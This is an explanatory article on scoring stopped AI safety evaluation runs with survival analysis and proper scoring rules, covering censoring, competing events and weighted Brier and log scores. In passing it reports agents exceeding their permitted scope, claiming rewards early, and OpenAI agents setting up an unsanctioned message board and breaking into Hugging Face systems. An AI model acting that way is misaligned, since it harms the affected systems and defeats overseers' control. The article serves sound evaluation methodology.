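# When stopped AI safety evaluation runs can be scored with survival methods

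## How an evaluation run becomes survival data

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model will do something its developers do not want, such as giving working instructions for a weapon or breaking out of the isolated computer it runs on. In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately try to provoke such behaviour. Testers learn little from one attempt, because a model may refuse a request forty times and grant it the forty-first, and an agent (a model that uses tools to do things like run commands and edit files) may stay within its limits for an hour before overstepping them. Testers therefore try repeatedly, and they want to know how long a model lasts as well as whether it fails.

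Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. It was developed to study patients and machine parts, and since 2025 several research groups have applied it to language models. Its characteristic difficulty is that observation often ends before the event happens. For example, when a medical study closes while some patients are still alive, the researchers know only that those patients were alive at their last visit.

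A run is one sequence of attempts against a model: repeated samples of a prompt, a conversation, or an agent working on a task. A campaign is the whole set of runs whose results the tester reports together. Many runs end without anything bad having happened, because the agent finishes its job, the software crashes, or the money runs out. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) manual for the evaluation software Inspect, recommends capping time, messages, turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or cost, because an agent can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing. A run's stopping rule is the rule or habit that decides when it ends. Campaigns have stopping rules too, and UK AISI's *Running Evals* lists an option that ends a task early based on the scores so far.

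### Clock and failure

To turn a run into a data point, the tester first needs a unit for counting time to failure. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counts outputs sampled from one prompt until an unsafe one appears. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts conversation turns, and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the attack strategies tried. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents up to 20 steps and recorded the first step at which an agent claimed a reward early. Inspect can also count tokens, dollars and minutes, and its count of minutes can either include or exclude time spent waiting for a busy server or for a person to approve an action.

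The choice of unit matters because a 2% risk per tool call can't be compared with a 2% risk per minute unless we know how many tool calls the agent makes per minute. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found 17 different units in use.

Before the campaign starts, the tester also needs to define failure, the unsafe event whose rate the campaign measures. Bouke counts a failure when an action outside the agent's permitted scope takes effect. If the environment blocks the action, the run continues. Another tester might count attempts as failures, and would find far more of them in the same transcripts. In one evaluation from the audit, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3.

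### Six runs and a survival curve

Suppose six runs of an agent, with steps as the clock and an unsafe output as the failure.

| Run | Last step | How it ended | Runs under observation at that step | Kaplan–Meier survival | Cumulative incidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Unsafe output | 6 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| B | 5 | Task completed | 5 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| C | 7 | Crash | 4 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
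| D | 9 | Unsafe output | 3 | 0.556 | 0.389 |
| E | 12 | Manual halt | 2 | 0.556 | 0.389 |
| F | 20 | Token limit | 1 | 0.556 | 0.389 |

The hazard is the probability of failing at the next step for a run that has reached that step. At step 3 six runs were going and one failed, which puts the estimated hazard at 1/6. At step 9 three were going and one failed, so 1/3. At every other step the estimate is zero. The survival curve gives the probability that a run gets past a given step without failing, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator builds it by multiplying together the chances of getting through each step:

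$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a step at which at least one run failed, $d_i$ is the number of failures at that step, and $n_i$ is the number of runs still under observation just before it. For the six runs, estimated survival at step 20 is 5/6 × 2/3, or 0.556, so the estimated risk of failure by that step is 44.4%.

That calculation treats runs B, C, E and F as censored, meaning that observation ended before any failure and gives only a lower limit on the failure time. Published tables often mark such a limit with a plus sign. *Time-To-Inconsistency* reports the median survival of low-risk conversations under one model as "7.8+" turns, because the test stopped at about eight. *Helpful to a Fault* instead records an infinite failure time for any harmful request that led to no failure under any strategy on the list. This causes no problem as long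 as nobody reads the curve past the last strategy tried.

Run C, which crashed, stays in the denominator through step 7 and then drops out. In effect, its weight goes to the runs still going. Each run starts out representing one sixth of the campaign, and after the crash D, E and F each also carry a third of C's share. D's failure at step 9 therefore counts for more than one run. Nobody saw what C would have done after step 7, so it seems reasonable to let the remaining runs represent it.

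The formula treats run B the same way, which is much less reasonable. B finished its task at step 5 and stopped, so it could not have produced an unsafe output at step 9. Yet the formula also gives B's sixth of the campaign to the runs that lasted longer, and counts a third of that sixth as failing when D fails.

Orthopaedic surgeons have met this problem with hip implants. A patient who dies can no longer need the implant replaced, and *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains that the Kaplan–Meier method overestimates the risk of replacement when it treats the dead as censored, because its validity rests on censored and uncensored patients having the same risk. An ending like B's is a competing event, one after which the failure can no longer occur in that run. The right tool is the cumulative incidence, the probability that a run has failed by a given time when competing events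 can end it first. Its standard estimator, named after Aalen and Johansen, is

$$\hat F(t)=\sum_{t_i\le t}\hat S_{\text{all}}(t_{i-1})\,\frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

where $\hat S_{\text{all}}$ is the probability of having had neither a failure nor a competing event. In the table, B's completion brings $\hat S_{\text{all}}$ down from 0.833 to 0.667. The failure at step 9 then adds 0.667 × 1/3, and the total comes to 38.9%. The 5.6 points between this and the Kaplan–Meier figure are B's imaginary failures.

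### Which endings are events and which are censoring

Whether a completion or a crash counts as a competing event or as censoring depends on the question, as *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) shows. The paper distinguishes the risk of an event in the world as it is, competing events included, from the risk if something had eliminated the competing events. An ending is censoring when it leaves the outcome of interest unknown. If the question concerns runs as they happen, completion is a competing event, because a completed run will never fail. Completion becomes censoring if the question is what would have happened had the agent not finished, because that outcome is unknown.

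| Ending | Failure in runs as they happen | Failure if nothing else had ended them |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe output | Failure | Failure |
| Task completed | Competing event | Censoring |
| Refusal that ends the run | Competing event | Censoring |
| Crash | Censoring, unless the same crash would end runs in ordinary use | Censoring |
| Token limit | Censoring, if the question reaches beyond the limit | Censoring, if the question reaches beyond the limit |
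| Manual halt | Censoring, unless the halt belongs to the system under test | Censoring |

Completing the task counts as a competing event only if it happens before the first unsafe act. Testers can easily get this wrong when a log records "completed" and "unsafe" in separate columns. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing office-style work on a computer, 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs (97.38%) also completed the task. A tester who classed every completed run as a competing event would miss nearly all the failures. Each of those runs failed at its first unsafe act, even though the agent went on to complete the task.

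Refusals are harder to classify. A refusal that ends the run is a competing event, and Bouke treats this kind of safe stop as a separate outcome alongside completion and failure. But a refusal in the middle of a conversation may not end the run, because an attacker can rephrase the request. If the tester simply gave up at that point, the run is censored, and labeling it a refusal is misleading. Refusals can also be reversed without an attacker. Bouke cites HopRefusalBench, a benchmark of search agents, in which further searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of refusals that had been correct at first. A model can also try to stop and fail. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, found that a misconfiguration had disabled the command, and tried to give up seven more times. Those attempts are evidence about the model, but they don't count as endings because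 the run continued.

A refusal can also be hard to find afterwards. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect scores a refused run by default, typically as zero, so it looks as if the model tried the task and failed. A tester can set Inspect to raise an error instead.

A crash is the clearest case of censoring when the test equipment causes it. The tester can repeat the run, but UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if only certain inputs trigger the bug, retrying gives those inputs extra attempts and shifts the results. Keeping only the second attempt also discards whatever the tester observed in the first before it crashed. The agent itself causes some crashes. An agent that fills its machine's memory would do so in ordinary use too, where the crash would end the run just as completion does.

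Whether a token limit leaves data missing depends on the period the question covers. According to Young and colleagues, a subject who reaches the end of the period of interest without an event has no missing data for that period. Run F lasted 20 steps, so it fully answers whether the run failed by step 20, but not whether it would have failed by step 50. Published evaluations seldom distinguish running out of budget from failing the task. In Bouke's audit, 79 of 102 evaluations grouped the two together.

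Operators routinely halt runs by hand. METR's guide *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* explains how to watch a live run and cancel a runaway tool call or the entire run. In UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*, an operator who cancels a run then chooses whether to score it or treat it as an error, and the halt appears in the log as a limit of type "operator". Such a halt is censoring if the tester is studying the model on its own, but a competing event if the model will always work under a monitor with the power to stop it.

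### Twenty steps of work

How much the choice matters is easiest to see with constant risks. At each step a run fails with probability 0.02, completes its task with probability 0.08, and otherwise continues. To fail at step 5, say, it must get through four steps with neither ending and then fail, which has probability 0.9⁴ × 0.02. Adding up such terms over K steps gives a formula that Bouke uses for agents that escape their limits:

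$$F(K)=\frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right]$$

with $e$ the hazard of failure and $h$ the hazard of ending in either way. Here $e$ = 0.02 and $h$ = 0.10, and by step 20 the cumulative incidence of failure is 17.6%. About 70% of runs have completed by then and 12% are still going.

Treating completions as censoring leaves the hazard of failure at 0.02 per step but assumes that nothing else removes a run. The estimated risk is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33.2%, nearly double the cumulative incidence. The gap widens with a longer limit, because this estimate climbs towards 100% while the cumulative incidence can never pass 20%, the share of all endings that are failures.

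The Kaplan–Meier estimate of failure risk is never below the estimate that accounts for competing events. *Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities* (2020) gives a short proof, based on the fact that competing events can only reduce the number of subjects left to fail. The size of the gap depends on the order of events as well as the share of runs that complete. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) compares two groups of 100 patients, each with 30 relapses and 40 deaths. In one group, all the deaths come first, leaving 60 patients. Half of them relapse, so Kaplan–Meier gives a risk of 0.50, although only 0.30 of the original group relapsed. In the other group, the relapses come first and both methods give 0.30. For an evaluation, the overestimate is therefore largest when most runs finish quickly and the few long ones fail late.

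Censoring completions can also distort a comparison between models. *Competing Risks* (2025) derives an overestimate that grows with the chance of a competing event, so in an evaluation it is largest for a model that finishes its tasks fast. For example, a second model that fails at the same 0.02 per step but completes at only 0.02 would have a cumulative incidence of failure of 27.9% by step 20, against 17.6% for the faster one. With completions censored, both models are estimated at 33.2% and look equally safe.

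The 33.2% is still meaningful as the share of runs that would fail within 20 steps if no run ever completed. That could be useful to someone who plans to give an agent one job after another without a pause. But the hypothetical is vague. Young and colleagues complain that in medicine "eliminating" deaths from other causes describes no particular treatment. An agent's run could at least be kept going by giving it a new task on completion or a task that nobody can complete, but these are different tests, and there is little reason to expect the same hazard in both.

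Even if the hypothetical question is the right one, the 33.2% is correct only if completed runs would have gone on failing at the same rate as the runs that did not complete. Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024) note in *Survival Models* that this assumption fails when the competing event and the event of interest share unobserved risk factors. Such factors are easy to imagine in agent runs. A hard task keeps an agent from finishing and may also make it more likely to cheat. A bold agent may both finish sooner and cause damage sooner.

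In this example, half of the runs have easy tasks, with a per-step probability of 0.15 for completion and 0.01 for failure. The other half have hard tasks, with 0.01 for completion and 0.03 for failure. At the first step, the averages are 0.08 for completion and 0.02 for failure, as before. The bold-agent case swaps the two failure probabilities, so the runs that tend to finish quickly are also more likely to fail. The last column assumes that removing completion would not change each run's failure probability.

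| Runs in the campaign | Failure by step 20 as runs happen | Kaplan–Meier with completions censored | Actual failure if no run could complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 17.6% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Slow finishers fail more | 24.0% | 39.8% | 31.9% |
| Quick finishers fail more | 16.5% | 24.5% | 31.9% |

In the second row, the easy runs leave early and the hard ones stay, so the estimator applies the hard runs' high failure rate to all runs. In the third row, the error is in the opposite direction. The tester cannot tell from step counts and endings alone which row describes the campaign. The first column avoids this problem because the cumulative incidence does not depend on what completed runs would have done next.

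Some evidence supports the hard-task story. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation set up an unsanctioned message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, yet 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Bouke calculates from this that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This suggests that being unable to finish a task and going out of bounds have a common cause, but the ratio is not a hazard because it compares tasks without counting steps.

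Completed runs are easier to handle, because a tester can choose to ask only about runs as they happen. That choice mostly doesn't help with crashes, limits and manual halts, which stop a run before anyone sees how it would have ended. Ordinary scoring either counts these runs or discards them. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* leaves a run with an error out of the average by default, and UK AISI has runs that hit a limit scored on whatever they had reached. With a scorer that looks for unsafe output, the six runs give a failure rate of 2 in 5 if the crashed run is dropped and the other two stopped runs count as safe. If the operator also marks the halted run as an error, the rate becomes 2 in 4. Discarding all three stopped runs gives 2 in 3, and counting them all as safe gives 2 in 6.

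Survival scoring keeps every run. Run C counts as seven steps without a failure, which is what the tester saw. The method assumes that C, had it continued, would have faced the same risk from step 8 onward as the runs that did continue. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual name for this assumption, non-informative censoring, which means that the reason observation ended is unrelated to when the event would have happened. If C crashed because a server lost power, the assumption is probably fine. If it crashed because the agent was tampering with the server, C was closer to failure than the runs that continued, and the estimated risk of failure is too low. The table doesn't distinguish between these cases, since it records both as a crash at step 7.

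## How the scores count a stopped run

The estimators in the last section infer a level of risk from finished runs, while a score measures how good a forecast made before the runs was. For example, a safety team might predict that an agent will fail with probability 0.02 at each step, or a statistical model might predict from a prompt how many samples it will take to get an unsafe answer. The score evaluates the forecaster, not the AI system under test, so a forecaster can score very well on a system that fails all the time.

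A scoring rule compares the forecast probabilities with what happened and returns a penalty. Some penalties that look reasonable reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a run has a 20% chance of failing, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and no failure as 0. An honest forecast of 0.2 gets an average penalty of 0.32, while a forecast of zero gets only 0.20. Squaring the difference fixes this, because the honest forecast's average penalty falls to 0.16 while the forecast of zero still gets 0.20.

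A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) shows why the strict version matters with an example of a rule that is proper but useless because it gives every forecast a penalty of 42.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A stopped run is awkward here, because there is no event whose probability one could look up. Guan (2021), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, uses the probability of what the tester did see, namely that nothing had happened yet:

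$$s=\begin{cases}-\log f_j(y) & \text{if event } j \text{ happened at step } y\\[2pt] -\log S(y) & \text{if the run was stopped after step } y\end{cases}$$

Here $f_j(y)$ is the forecast probability that event $j$, such as a failure or a completion, happens at step $y$, and $S(y)$ is the forecast probability that no event has happened by the end of step $y$.

In the twenty-step example, the forecast gives each step a failure probability of 0.02 and a total event probability of 0.10. A run that fails at step 3 must first get through two steps without an event, so its forecast probability is 0.9² × 0.02 = 0.0162 and its penalty is 4.12. A run stopped after step 3 with no event has a forecast probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 and a penalty of 0.32.

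Only the comparison between forecasters on the same runs counts, so stopping runs early doesn't make a forecaster look good, even though the penalty is small. Suppose a more optimistic rival puts the failure probability at 0.01 and agrees about completions. The rival's penalty is 0.28 on the stopped run, about 0.03 lower than the first forecaster's, and 4.79 on the failed run, 0.67 higher. One failure at step 3 therefore outweighs about twenty runs stopped after step 3. Each step without a failure or completion is weak evidence for the optimist, and a stopped run supplies as many of these steps as the tester watched.

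### Where the proof needs independence

Guan proves that this score is strictly proper if the stopping time is independent of the time and type of the event.

Call $r$ the record of a run, such as "failed at step 3" or "stopped after step 7", and let $p(r)$ be the actual probability of that record. Let $a_P(r)$ be the event part of its probability under the true distribution $P$, which is $f_j(y)$ for an event and $S(y)$ for a stop. Let $a_Q(r)$ be the same thing under the forecast $Q$, so that the penalty is $-\log a_Q(r)$. The proof starts from the excess score, meaning how much more the forecast costs on average than the truth would:

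$$\sum_r p(r)\,\big[\log a_P(r)-\log a_Q(r)\big]=\sum_r p(r)\,\log\frac{a_P(r)}{a_Q(r)}$$

The steps so far use only the definition of an average and a rule for logarithms. Next, Guan multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $g(r)$, the stopping part of the probability. This is the chance that the stopping time was $y$ or later if the run had an event at step $y$, or exactly $y$ if the run was stopped at step $y$.

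$$=\sum_r p(r)\,\log\frac{a_P(r)\,g(r)}{a_Q(r)\,g(r)}$$

The $g(r)$ terms cancel, so this step is valid for any stopping rule. It is also the reason the log score needs no model of the stopping rule. Independence comes in at the following line:

$$=\sum_r \pi_P(r)\,\log\frac{\pi_P(r)}{\pi_Q(r)},\qquad \pi_P(r)=a_P(r)\,g(r),\quad \pi_Q(r)=a_Q(r)\,g(r)$$

This line replaces $p(r)$ with $\pi_P(r)$. In other words, it takes the actual probability of the record "failed at step 3" to be the chance of failing at step 3 times the chance that the stopping time was 3 or later. Multiplying the two is legitimate if they are independent. (Guan assumes independence in the set-up and writes $\pi_P$ from the start. Separate symbols make it easier to see where the assumption does its work.)

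The last expression is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So no forecast can score better on average than the true distribution, and a forecast can score as well only if it matches the true distribution at every step that some runs can reach. If there is a fixed cap, anything forecast beyond it is not scored.

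Without independence, $p(r)$ and $\pi_P(r)$ are different numbers, the sum is no longer a divergence, and it can be negative. Suppose an alert operator manages to halt half of the runs that are about to fail, just before they do. Of every 1,000 runs that would have entered a given step, 20 would have failed there. The operator halts 10 of them and the other 10 fail, so the tester sees 10 failures among 990 runs. The forecast with the best expected score now has a failure probability of about 0.01, when the true figure is 0.02. The optimistic rival would win. (The log score can survive on a somewhat weaker condition than full independence, but not on one that lets this operator through.)

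Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove the same result for a single type of event by a different route. Their argument is easy to follow with I. J. Good's original log score, and it considers one stopping time at a time. If a run is due to stop after step 3, and it can fail or complete, only seven records are possible: a failure at step 1, 2 or 3, a completion at step 1, 2 or 3, or neither by the end of step 3. The forecast gives these seven records probabilities that add up to 1, so scoring them is an ordinary use of the log score, which is proper. The same holds for every other stopping time, and an average of proper scores is proper. The independence assumption here is that runs due to stop after step 3 have the same distribution of failure times as all the others.

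### Scores that use weights

The other family of scores asks a simpler question: had the run failed by step 10, or not? The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the answer, and it is strictly proper when the tester knows the answer for every run. For a run that crashed at step 7 the tester doesn't know. Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, dealt with this by leaving such runs out and counting others more heavily to make up for them. Schoop, Beyersmann and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying the Predictive Accuracy of Time to Event Models*, extended the score to competing risks. In the form that *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) uses, it amounts to

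$$BS(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(t)\,\big[\mathbb 1\{\text{run } i \text{ failed by } t\}-\hat F(t)\big]^2$$

where $\hat F(t)$ is the forecast cumulative incidence of failure and the weight $w_i(t)$ depends on how the run ended:

- A run stopped before step $t$, with no event, gets weight 0.
- A run with an event at step $y$, no later than $t$, gets $1/G(y^-)$, where $G(y^-)$ is the chance of not having been stopped before $y$.
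- A run still under observation after step $t$ gets $1/G(t)$, where $G(t)$ is the chance of not having been stopped by then.

Inverse-probability weighting counts an observed run more heavily the less likely it was to escape censoring. Suppose a server fault stops 5% of the active runs after each step. A run that would fail at step 9 has to escape the fault eight times, which has a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 66.3%. Of 1,000 such runs, the tester sees about 663 fail. Each counts as 1/0.663, or about 1.51 runs, which brings the total back to about 1,000.

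The tester usually has to estimate $G$. A common method is Kaplan–Meier with the roles reversed, so that stops count as events and failures and completions count as censoring. In the six-run campaign, one of the four runs still going at step 7 was stopped there, so $G$ falls from 1 to 3/4. The table gives scores for all six runs under a forecast with a 0.02 probability of failure and a 0.08 probability of completion at each step. The weighted scores are taken at step 10, by which point the forecast probabilities are 13.0% for failure, 52.1% for completion and 34.9% for neither.

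| Run | How it ended | Guan's log score | Weight at step 10 | Weighted Brier score | Weighted log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe output, step 3 | 4.12 | 1 | 0.756 | 2.04 |
| B | Task completed, step 5 | 2.95 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.65 |
| C | Crash, step 7 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Unsafe output, step 9 | 4.75 | 1.33 | 1.009 | 2.72 |
| E | Manual halt, step 12 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.023 | 1.40 |
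| F | Token limit, step 20 | 2.11 | 1.33 | 0.023 | 1.40 |
| Mean | | 2.66 | | 0.305 | 1.37 |

Run C gets a weight of zero, and D, E and F each take on a third of its original weight, as in the Kaplan–Meier curve. The weights still add up to six. The single forecast with the lowest weighted Brier score on these runs is (1 + 1.33)/6, or 38.9%, which is the Aalen–Johansen estimate from before. So the score relies on the same assumption about C as the estimator, and it would be wrong in the same cases.

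The zero applies only to steps after the stop. At step 5 the tester knows that C had not failed, so C counts in full. At step 15 run E has dropped out as well, and F, the only run left, counts as 2.67 runs. A single run can therefore decide the score. Zobolas and colleagues found in simulations that the Brier score at a late time did not distinguish well between good and bad forecasts. They suggest test sets of at least 50 to 100.

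The last column is the weighted log loss that Alberge and colleagues introduced. It keeps the same weights but replaces the squared difference with minus the log of the probability given to the run's status at step 10 (failed, completed or neither). They use this loss to train a forecasting model. Each round of training draws a random time for each subject, and a stopped subject counts if the draw falls before its stop and has weight zero if it falls after. They evaluate the trained model with the weighted Brier score, because grading it on the loss it was trained to minimise would be circular. Their proof that the log loss is strictly proper also needs independence, because it splits the joint probability of an event time and a stopping time into a product. That split is needed for the chance of escaping censoring to cancel against the weight, as the 66.3% did against the 1.51.

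### What each kind of score must know about the stopping rule

Guan's score can be computed from the forecast and the run's record alone, while the weighted scores also require $G$. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by deriving both from one method, which cuts the forecast off at the time the campaign stopped the run and scores what is left.

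If a run fails at step 3, its penalty under the log score depends on the forecast probability of failing at step 3, which is the same whether the run would otherwise have been stopped at step 5 or step 500. For a Brier score at step 10, the stopping time does matter. A run due to stop at step 5 could never have shown whether it would last to step 10, so it should contribute nothing, even if it failed first. But often nobody knows when a failed run would have been stopped, so the score has to average over the possible stopping times, which requires their probabilities.

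If those probabilities are wrong, a bad forecast can score best even when stopping is harmless. Suppose a campaign has 500 runs on hard tasks and 500 on easy ones. Every run has a 30% risk of failing, always before step 5. At step 5, a cost-cutting rule stops 80% of the remaining hard runs and 20% of the remaining easy ones, chosen at random. This stops half of the remaining runs overall, so a single estimate of $G$ for the whole campaign gives each surviving run a weight of 2. The hard tasks then have 150 failures and 70 surviving runs that count as 140, so the best-scoring forecast for them is 52%. For the easy tasks it is 21%. The figure for the whole campaign is still 30%, so it doesn't show the error. Estimating $G$ separately for each type of task makes 30% the best-scoring forecast for both.

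Rindt and colleagues built a case of this kind to show that pooled weights can reverse a ranking. The true distribution had a Brier score of 0.220 and a false one had 0.204, where lower is better. The log score ranked them correctly. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) notes that implementations still typically pool the weights, using one Kaplan–Meier estimate of $G$ for everybody.

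Estimating $G$ in more detail can cause a problem, because some kinds of run may turn out to have almost no chance of being observed to the end. In some of their tests, Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, cap the weights at 100, so that one subject counts as at most 100 subjects. This makes the score more stable but also biases it. On data about customers cancelling a music subscription, the choice of cap affected which of two forecasting methods scored better.

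In the extreme case, the limit can be predicted exactly, for example because each task has its own fixed number of steps. A run due to stop at step 5 can't be observed at step 10. It counts as a failure if it fails before its limit and gets weight zero otherwise, so the best-scoring forecast for such runs is certain failure. Kvamme and Borgan avoid this by dropping the weights and scoring step 10 only on runs whose limit was at least 10, whether or not they failed before reaching it. This works for a token limit set in advance, which the tester can look up for every run, but not for crashes, because nobody knows when a run that failed at step 3 would have crashed.

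The estimated stopping probabilities also must not depend on the forecast being scored. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores that recalculate their adjustment from each forecast, and in one of four simulated settings several of these ranked the true forecast last of five. Scores with a fixed adjustment always ranked it first. In an evaluation, this means estimating $G$ once, preferably on other runs, and using the same weights for every forecaster.

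The log score is probably the safer choice for comparing forecasters on runs with ordinary crashes. It doesn't require a model of the stopping rule, but it assumes that stopping and failure are independent given what the forecaster knew. That assumption fails if operators halt runs more readily when a monitor flags something suspicious and the forecaster saw only the prompt, because the flags predict both the halt and the failure. Guan's score can't adjust for the flags. A weighted score can, because the tester can estimate $G$ separately for flagged and unflagged runs, as long as some of the flagged runs were allowed to continue.

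## What non-informative censoring requires

Guan's proof for the log score assumes that a run's stopping time is independent of when and how the run would have ended. Few testers can guarantee this. An operator who reads transcripts doesn't halt runs at random, and even a tester who never reads them may give hard tasks a smaller budget than easy ones. The scores can still be used with some dependence, but how much is acceptable depends on what "non-informative" means, and statisticians use the word for several different assumptions.

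### Several assumptions with one name

The simplest of these assumptions is that stopping time is fully independent of event time. This holds when a power cut hits a random selection of servers. It also holds when every run is capped at 20 steps, because a constant stopping time can't depend on event time.

Independence given recorded features is a weaker assumption. It allows the tester to stop some kinds of run more often than others, as long as the choice of which runs to stop within each kind is unrelated to when they would fail. Suppose 1,000 runs are about to enter step 6. Half have hard tasks and a 6% chance of failing at that step, and half have easy tasks and a 2% chance, so 40 would fail and the true hazard is 4%. To save money, the tester first stops 400 of the hard runs, chosen at random. Of the remaining 600 runs, 6 hard ones and 10 easy ones fail, so the estimated hazard for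 the campaign is 2.7%. The separate estimates for hard and easy tasks are still 6% and 2%, and anyone who knows the original mix can use it to weight them and get 4%.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* relies on non-informative censoring. Its method caps the number of samples for each prompt. The cap may depend on the prompt, but the tester can't change it in response to the model's answers, because that would tie the stopping time to the failure time and invalidate the method's guarantee.

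A tester may, though, react to what happens. Commenges and Gégout-Petit, in *Likelihood inference for incompletely observed stochastic processes*, call stopping ignorable if an analyst can treat the stopping times as fixed in advance and still reach the same conclusions about the events. They prove that stopping is ignorable if the decision depends only on what the researchers have observed so far. In one of their examples, doctors track an immune-cell count in people with HIV and schedule the next visit three months later if the count is at least 500, one month later if it is below 200, and two months later otherwise. This is ignorable because the counts are in the data, but it would not be if the doctors also took account of symptoms that the model leaves out.

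The two papers are compatible because they differ in what the analyst knows. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds*, the analyst knows the prompt and whether each answer was unsafe. All runs of a prompt that are still going have the same history of safe answers, so a rule that uses only this history, such as "stop after ten safe answers", amounts to a cap on the number of answers. A tester who reacts to anything more, such as answers that were nearly unsafe, uses information the analysis lacks. The result on ignorable stopping applies to this tester only if the data include the near misses and the model of failure accounts for them.

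The terminology is inconsistent. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, use "independent censoring" for an assumption that doesn't require the stopping time and the event time to be independent, and they concede that the term may not be ideal. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) uses "non-informative" only for a special case of independence, in which the distribution of event times also gives no information about the distribution of stopping times. A tester who caps every run at half the model's average failure time, known from earlier work, would violate that requirement because the average can be calculated from the cap, but the survival curve up to the cap would still be correct.

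Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, uses "informative" in yet another sense. Topol sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small language models up to ten times, and calls the censoring "informative" because resisting every attempt is evidence of robustness. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, withstood all ten attempts on 56 of the 60 prompts. All censoring is informative in this sense, since every stopped run counts as some number of steps without a failure. Non-informative censoring requires that a stopped run have the same later risk as a comparable run that continued. Topol's censoring comes about as close to this condition as possible, because the cap was the same for every prompt and every model.

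### The weakest condition that works

Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, worked out how strong an assumption about censoring the standard estimators require. They allowed for several types of event, which suits runs that can either fail or complete their task. They compared eight assumptions and found that these reduce to two conditions, each with four equivalent forms.

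The weaker condition, identifiability, requires the hazards among runs still under observation to equal the true hazards at every step that some observed runs reach. If the runs are independent and identically distributed, the Aalen–Johansen estimates converge on the true cumulative incidences if and only if this condition holds. A rule that ends a whole campaign at once makes the runs depend on one another, so it needs separate treatment. The stronger condition, representativity, requires runs stopped at a given step to have the same future risk as all the runs that would have survived past it.

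| Condition | Overgaard and Hansen's name for the form | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Identity of forces of mortality | At each step, the event rates among runs under observation are the true hazards. |
| Identifiability | Weak martingale property | Someone who sees only the campaign's records, and bets on each observed run's next step at odds set by the true hazards, breaks even on average. |
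| Identifiability | Status-independent observation | Runs that have an event at a given step are as likely to be under observation then as all runs that last until that step. |
| Identifiability | Constant-sum property | Take the chance that the tester sees an event that happens at a given step. Add, for each earlier step, the share of runs stopped there divided by the share that would survive past it. The total is 1. |
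| Representativity | Strong martingale property | The bettor also breaks even on the unseen futures of stopped runs, knowing which runs the tester stopped and when. |
| Representativity | Non-prognostic observation | Runs still under observation after a given step have the same future as all runs that survive past it. |
| Representativity | Non-prognostic censoring | Runs stopped at a given step have the same future as all runs that survive past it. |
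| Representativity | Existence of an independent censoring time | One could give every run a stopping time, unrelated to when and how the run ends, that would produce the same records. |

Representativity implies identifiability, but the reverse isn't true, because errors from different stops can cancel out. In this example, 1,000 runs have a true hazard of 10% at each of three steps. After step 1, one operator halts 100 runs that look erratic. After step 2, another halts 90 that look dull. The table gives the number of failures at each step, including those that would have happened in the stopped runs.

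| Step | Runs under observation | Runs halted after step 1 | Runs halted after step 2 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 1,000 | – | – | 100 of 1,000 |
| 2 | 80 of 800 | 10 of 100 | – | 90 of 900 |
| 3 | 63 of 630 | 18 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 81 of 810 |

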